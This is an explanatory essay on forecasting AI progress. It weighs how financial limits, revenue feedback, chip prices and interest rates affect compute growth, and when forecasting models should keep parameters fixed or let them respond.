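Suppose a firm has $10 billion of revenue to spend on compute but plans to spend $30 billion. Its revenue quadruples every year, and its planned spending triples. It needs $20 billion from investors in the first year, then $50 billion, $110 billion and $170 billion, before revenue overtakes spending in the fifth year. If investors never provide more than $50 billion a year, the firm has to cut its third-year budget from $270 billion to $210 billion. At 4.5 index points per doubling of training compute, the cut lowers the index by less than 2 points.

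If revenue only tripled each year, the same limit would cut the third-year budget to $140 billion and reduce progress by more than 4 points. The firm would also always need investors. A limit on outside money therefore slows progress most when revenue is disappointing, which is also when investors are most likely to impose one.

The developers of the AI Futures Model find that the leading firm's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the capabilities index. Under the scaling law of Cunningham and colleagues, a tenfold increase in training compute also adds 15 points. Taken at face value, these figures imply that ten times the compute would bring in ten times the revenue, just enough to pay for it. The loop from revenue to training compute would then have a strength of 1 even without better algorithms.

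The true figure is probably lower, because revenue also rises when customers find new uses for existing models or when firms move chips from research to customers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that the fitted curve leaves out such causes. Rising chip prices weaken the loop further. At a supply elasticity of 1, ten times the revenue buys only 3.2 times the compute, which halves the loop's strength.

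### The size of the economy

At the end of 2025, the leading AI firms had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. On that trend, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, about as much as the world produced annually in the early 2020s. The AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight, because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but admits that there is "something silly" about it.

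Spending would reach its limit sooner. Suppose AI firms together spend $1 trillion a year on compute, or 1 percent of a $100 trillion world economy, and multiply that by 2.2 every year, as fast as OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing. In just over four years, they would be spending a quarter of today's world output, about the share that GATE's planner chooses. If they could not take a larger share, their spending could then grow only as fast as the economy. Even if the economy grew at GATE's 23 percent a year, spending growth would fall from 120 percent a year to 23 percent.

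Davidson's simple model has a similar limit. The effective compute of the largest training run grows fivefold a year at first, but only 2.5-fold once developers can't claim a larger share of the world's AI chips. The size of the economy will almost certainly make long-run progress slower than today's trends imply, though it is unclear when the slowdown will start. Extending the spending trend far into the 2030s assumes that AI will have transformed the economy by then.

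### Higher interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that interest rates should rise when people expect AI to bring very fast growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. (Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, because savings would be useless afterwards.) The standard formula is

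real interest rate = impatience + η × growth of consumption per person

where η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and η is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent a year, but 24 percent when it grows by 23 percent.

At the higher rate, chips that earn $1 billion a year for five years are worth $2.7 billion instead of $4.6 billion. A power plant that earns $1 billion a year for 30 years is worth $4.2 billion instead of $19.6 billion. High rates therefore discourage long-lived investments most, including the power plants and chip factories that already take longest to build. Fast growth would also raise what these assets earn, so investment would fall by less than these figures suggest and might rise.

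GATE includes this brake because its planner compares present and future consumption in the same way. Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model and the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues leave it out, so their forecasts may be too fast if growth accelerates sharply. GATE doesn't calculate market interest rates, so nobody can compare its forecasts directly with bond investors' expectations. In separate work, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish conclude from low real interest rates that investors didn't expect explosive growth soon. This would help explain why real investors spend so much less than GATE's planner.

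### The fall in AI shares

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 made outside money more expensive. If a company's share price falls 11 percent, as CoreWeave's and Nebius's did in a day, it has to issue about 12 percent more shares to raise the same amount. That alone would stop few projects, but a long slump could also make lenders cautious.

None of the four models could have predicted the fall in share prices, because GATE's planner only ever becomes more confident and the other three take most or all of their spending from trends, plans or assumptions. A few weeks of share prices are also weak evidence about investment over several years, since prices could recover and firms with fast-growing revenue will need less outside money. The fall is therefore a reason to consider a wider range of investment paths, but not yet to lower the central forecast. Competition between AI firms also adds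 uncertainty, but it does not clearly make the forecast progress slower.

Uncertainty about the technology can matter more than any of these financial limits. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that changing one could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The model's August version relies less on time horizons, which should make the forecast less sensitive to this parameter.

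Forecasts have also moved without a change in the compute path. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, the project shortened its forecasts again after METR's study of Anthropic.

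## When is a fixed parameter the better choice?

If changing one of a model's 33 parameters can move its forecast by two decades, a simpler model may be safer. The case for fixing a parameter has four premises. Past trends have been steady. A steady trend already includes whatever feedback was at work while it lasted. Every response added to a model requires a number that nobody has measured well. Responses take time, so leaving them out adds little error to a short-term forecast.

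### A model with almost nothing to fit

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, show how far a very simple model can go. They relate the output of AI research to two inputs:

output = A × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Compute is the stock of computing power in the United States, and researchers are computer scientists and systems analysts. The exponents come from national accounts. In 2017, American research and development firms paid their employees about 80 percent of the value they added, and in competitive markets that share equals the elasticity of output with respect to labor. Douglas and Verstyuk fit only the constant A, once for each measure of output, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its shape.

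The model accounts for 93 percent of the variation in AI patents, 88 percent for AI papers, and 66 to 79 percent for four measures of performance, including chess ratings and an index that combines thousands of benchmarks. Computing power doubled about every two years. With an exponent of 0.2, that means output doubles every ten years, as papers and patents did. The "AI winters", when funding for the field collapsed, don't stand out as exceptions.

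The benchmark index grew much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk hold AI's share of all compute constant but suspect that it has risen. Nvidia's revenue, a rough proxy, rose from 3 to 18 percent of American investment in computer equipment between 2010 and 2022. But at an exponent of 0.2, a sixfold rise in AI's share would mean that compute raised output 3.3-fold over those 12 years instead of 2.3-fold, only a small part of the 16-fold growth of an index that doubles every three years. If AI compute instead doubled every six months, as it did in the training runs of leading models, the model would fit the benchmarks better but would no longer fit the papers.

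A good fit is also weaker evidence for a model when all the series rise steadily, because any curve with roughly the right slope will explain most of the variation. The model takes compute and staff as given, so a forecaster still has to predict them. It also does not specify how AI changes research productivity, the most disputed of the feedback loops.

### Feedback that the trend already contains

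Algorithmic progress looks steady partly because analysts assume a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain that they had only an average growth rate, and they consider the evidence for a constant rate quite weak. Better-measured trends have changed pace. Sales of AI computing power now grow more slowly than in 2023, while the time horizon of AI agents grows faster. A forecast of that time horizon based on the old seven-month doubling time, made just before it fell to four months, would have been 20 percent too low after three months and 59 percent too low after a year.

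The second premise is stronger. Suppose outside spending alone would raise capabilities by 7 index points a year, and a feedback loop with a strength of 0.3 amplifies this to 7/(1 − 0.3) = 10 points. A forecast that extends the 10-point trend already includes the loop, so adding it again would count the feedback twice and give 10/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3 points.

Extending the trend works only while the loop's strength stays the same. If the strength rises to 0.5, the same outside spending yields 14 points. Trends measured up to 2024 include the economic loop, since investors were already buying chips in the hope of later revenue, but they include very little of AI's help with research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labor before 2025 and call 2024 a borderline case. The premise is therefore a good reason not to add an economic loop to a spending trend, but it does little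 to justify ignoring AI's growing role in research.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

Cunningham and colleagues need five more elasticities when they add economic loops to their model. Their table of evidence lists "No data available" for the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, an input they need even without those loops. Errors also multiply along a loop. If a loop has three links, and each estimate could independently be off by a factor of two in either direction, the strength of the whole loop is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3. A best estimate of 0.6 would then have a range from 0.2 to 2, which is too wide to show whether growth will accelerate.

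Even detailed feedback models leave responses out for this reason. Tadepalli leaves the question of how developers divide compute between training, experiments and AI researchers to future research. Ho and Whitfill note that economists developed the idea production function for economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year. Applying it to effort that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years goes far beyond the evidence.

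However, fixing a parameter also means assuming a value for it. A constant chip price implies that the supply elasticity is infinite, but the rent increases of 2026 suggest it is roughly 0.5 to 1.9, and any value in that range is a better guess. If all AI firms tripled their budgets, they would get 1.4 to 2.1 times the compute at those elasticities, compared with 3 times at a constant price.

Not knowing how a parameter responds is a better reason to keep it fixed when even the kind of response is unclear. Whitfill and Wu's two models explain 86 and 98 percent of the variation in the same 27 observations, yet researchers can replace compute in one model but not the other. The second model's better fit is not a reason to prefer it, because part of that fit is automatic: Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute as a fixed fraction of training compute and then used training compute to explain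 it.

### Why different models fit the same past

Economists call it an identification problem when several models fit the data equally well but imply different causes. The problem is severe in AI because compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially.

Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year. A fixed trend fits this history perfectly, and so does an idea production function with λ and β both equal to 0.2 or both equal to 1. Now suppose effort stops growing, perhaps because a government freezes the supply of chips and firms stop hiring. The table shows how much efficiency improves after the freeze.

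| Time since the freeze | Fixed trend | λ = β = 0.2 | λ = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.32 times | 1.31 times | 1.27 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 13 times | 4.3 times |
| 5 years | 243 times | 41 times | 6.5 times |

The return to research is 1 in both responsive models, so even a perfect estimate of r wouldn't show which one is right. Nordhaus's objection to learning curves is similar, since time and experience usually rise together and their effects are hard to separate.

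Erdil and colleagues show that even a long history can be of little help in estimating λ and β separately. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy, productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations are worth only about 3 independent ones for this purpose. Getting the equivalent of 30 would take nearly 600 years of data at that correlation. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. Anyone who believes that research drives growth therefore needs other evidence, though this result doesn't show that research is useless.

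Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, a free chess program, because the amount of testing by its developers fluctuated more. Their estimate of r is 0.83, below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, whereas dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, which is above it. They also compared a fixed model with a responsive one, in which testing effort matters, by fitting both to the first 80 percent of the data and checking them against the rest. The responsive model gave the later data a probability about 16 times as high, which they consider only a slight advantage.

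Causation could also run the other way if developers test more when the program is improving quickly. To rule this out, Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument, meaning something that affects progress only by changing research effort, but they found none they trusted.

### How short is a short horizon?

In the table above, the models differ by at most 3 percent after three months, which supports the fourth premise. Research builds up slowly, so a change in effort takes time to show in the level of technology. The same is true of learning in chip factories.

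Prices and budgets can change much faster, as they did when H100 rents jumped and when OpenAI rapidly shifted research compute to coding inference. A fixed parameter can therefore be badly wrong within half a year if it describes a price or a decision that firms can quickly reverse.

Over longer horizons, the gap could be very large. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60 percent chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software will deliver more than three years' worth of progress in less than a year.

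### What the track record shows

The best-known pair of forecasts is by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. In 2020, Cotra compared the growth of effective compute with several estimates of how much human-level AI would need, some based on the human brain. Assuming fixed trends, she got a median date of 2053. Davidson's 2023 model added feedback from AI to research and moved the date to 2043 (or 2040, according to the AI Futures Project).

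Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's and Davidson's models with later data, using a review by John Crox. Both models assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. About three quarters of the error, measured in logarithms, came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold. Correcting the growth rates in Davidson's model moves its forecast 13 years earlier, to 2030, which is a larger change than the 10-year gap between Cotra's forecast and Davidson's.

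This comparison can't show whether adding feedback improves a forecast. Nobody can score the dates until such AI arrives, and the growth rate that went wrong was an assumption in both models. Other forecasts add a little evidence:

| Forecast | Type | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon trend (2025) | Fixed trend | Doubles every 7 months | Recently doubled about every 4 months |
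| GATE (2025) | Economic feedback | AI investment of $25 trillion would be best in 2025 | Actual investment was about 50 times smaller |
| AI Futures Project (August 2026) | Technological feedback | Less than a 4 percent chance that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November | The project estimates that this happened |

The fixed trends were too slow, while the feedback models' forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But these forecasts cover different quantities and periods, and GATE's figure is what an ideal planner would spend, not a prediction of what investors would do. The record is much too limited to rank the two approaches. It does suggest that a forecaster with extra time should use it to measure current growth rates before adding another feedback loop.

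### Evidence that could separate the models

The most useful evidence would come from changes in compute that are unrelated to how promising AI research looks. The rise in compute rents in 2026 doesn't qualify, because better AI caused part of the demand behind it. A fall in rents caused by new supply is more informative. It would benefit firms that rent by the month sooner than firms with five-year contracts. If algorithms respond to compute, the first group's algorithms should then improve faster relative to the second group's, whereas a fixed trend implies no such change.

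Export controls offer a similar comparison between Chinese and American developers, but distillation makes it harder to interpret. Local politics may provide a cleaner test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Whether a project is stopped probably has little to do with the state of AI research, although a developer that loses one site may build elsewhere.

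The randomized experiments within firms that Cunningham and colleagues propose would avoid most of these problems. If teams with twice the compute make 41 percent more progress, the elasticity is 0.5. But as Ho and Whitfill point out, checking whether an algorithm works in the largest training runs requires a run of that size, so the results might not hold at the frontier. Teams at one firm also share ideas, which would make the measured difference too small.

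Publishing spending shares would be much easier. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending. With their growth rates for OpenAI, r is between 0.93 and 0.99 across that range. But with fixed chips and a σ of 1, the strength of a software loop is r times labor's share, which is 0.40 if compute's share is 59 percent and 0.23 if it is 75 percent. Knowing the exact share would therefore narrow the estimate of the loop's strength considerably, even though it would barely change r.

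### A rule for choosing

A modeller can decide whether to include a response by first estimating its size:

effect on the forecast ≈ elasticity × expected departure of the driver from its past trend × share of the response completed within the horizon

A parameter may respond to a driver such as demand for chips or research effort, whose departure from its baseline is measured in logarithms. If the effect of that response is smaller than the forecast's usual error, the parameter can stay fixed. If the effect is larger, the choice depends on how accurate the estimate of the elasticity is. When the estimate's likely error is smaller than the estimate itself, including the response reduces the forecast's expected error. Otherwise the central forecast should leave the response out, and the modeller should show separately what happens if it is strong.

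| Forecast | Size of the response | Quality of measurement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency 3 months after research effort stops growing | At most 3 percent | Poor | Keep the trend fixed |
| Compute that firms get within a year if all of them triple their budgets | 32 to 52 percent less | Rough, but the direction is clear | Let the price respond |
| Algorithmic efficiency 5 years after research effort stops growing | 6 to 37 times lower | Poor, but the direction is clear | Let progress respond and report a range |
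| Research effort if AI increases research labor tenfold but compute stays fixed | From no gain to 4.6-fold | Two models disagree | Report both cases, not an average |
| Spending per firm after a second firm enters a race | From 12 percent less to 31 percent more | Direction unknown | Keep it fixed and widen the range |

Policy forecasts usually need a responsive parameter, even when the measurement is poor, because a cap or tax deliberately moves the parameter's driver off its past trend, as Lucas warned. The right choice can also change over time. In 2023, a forecaster looking one year ahead could reasonably ignore AI's contribution to AI research, but one looking from late 2026 to 2028 can't, because METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI.
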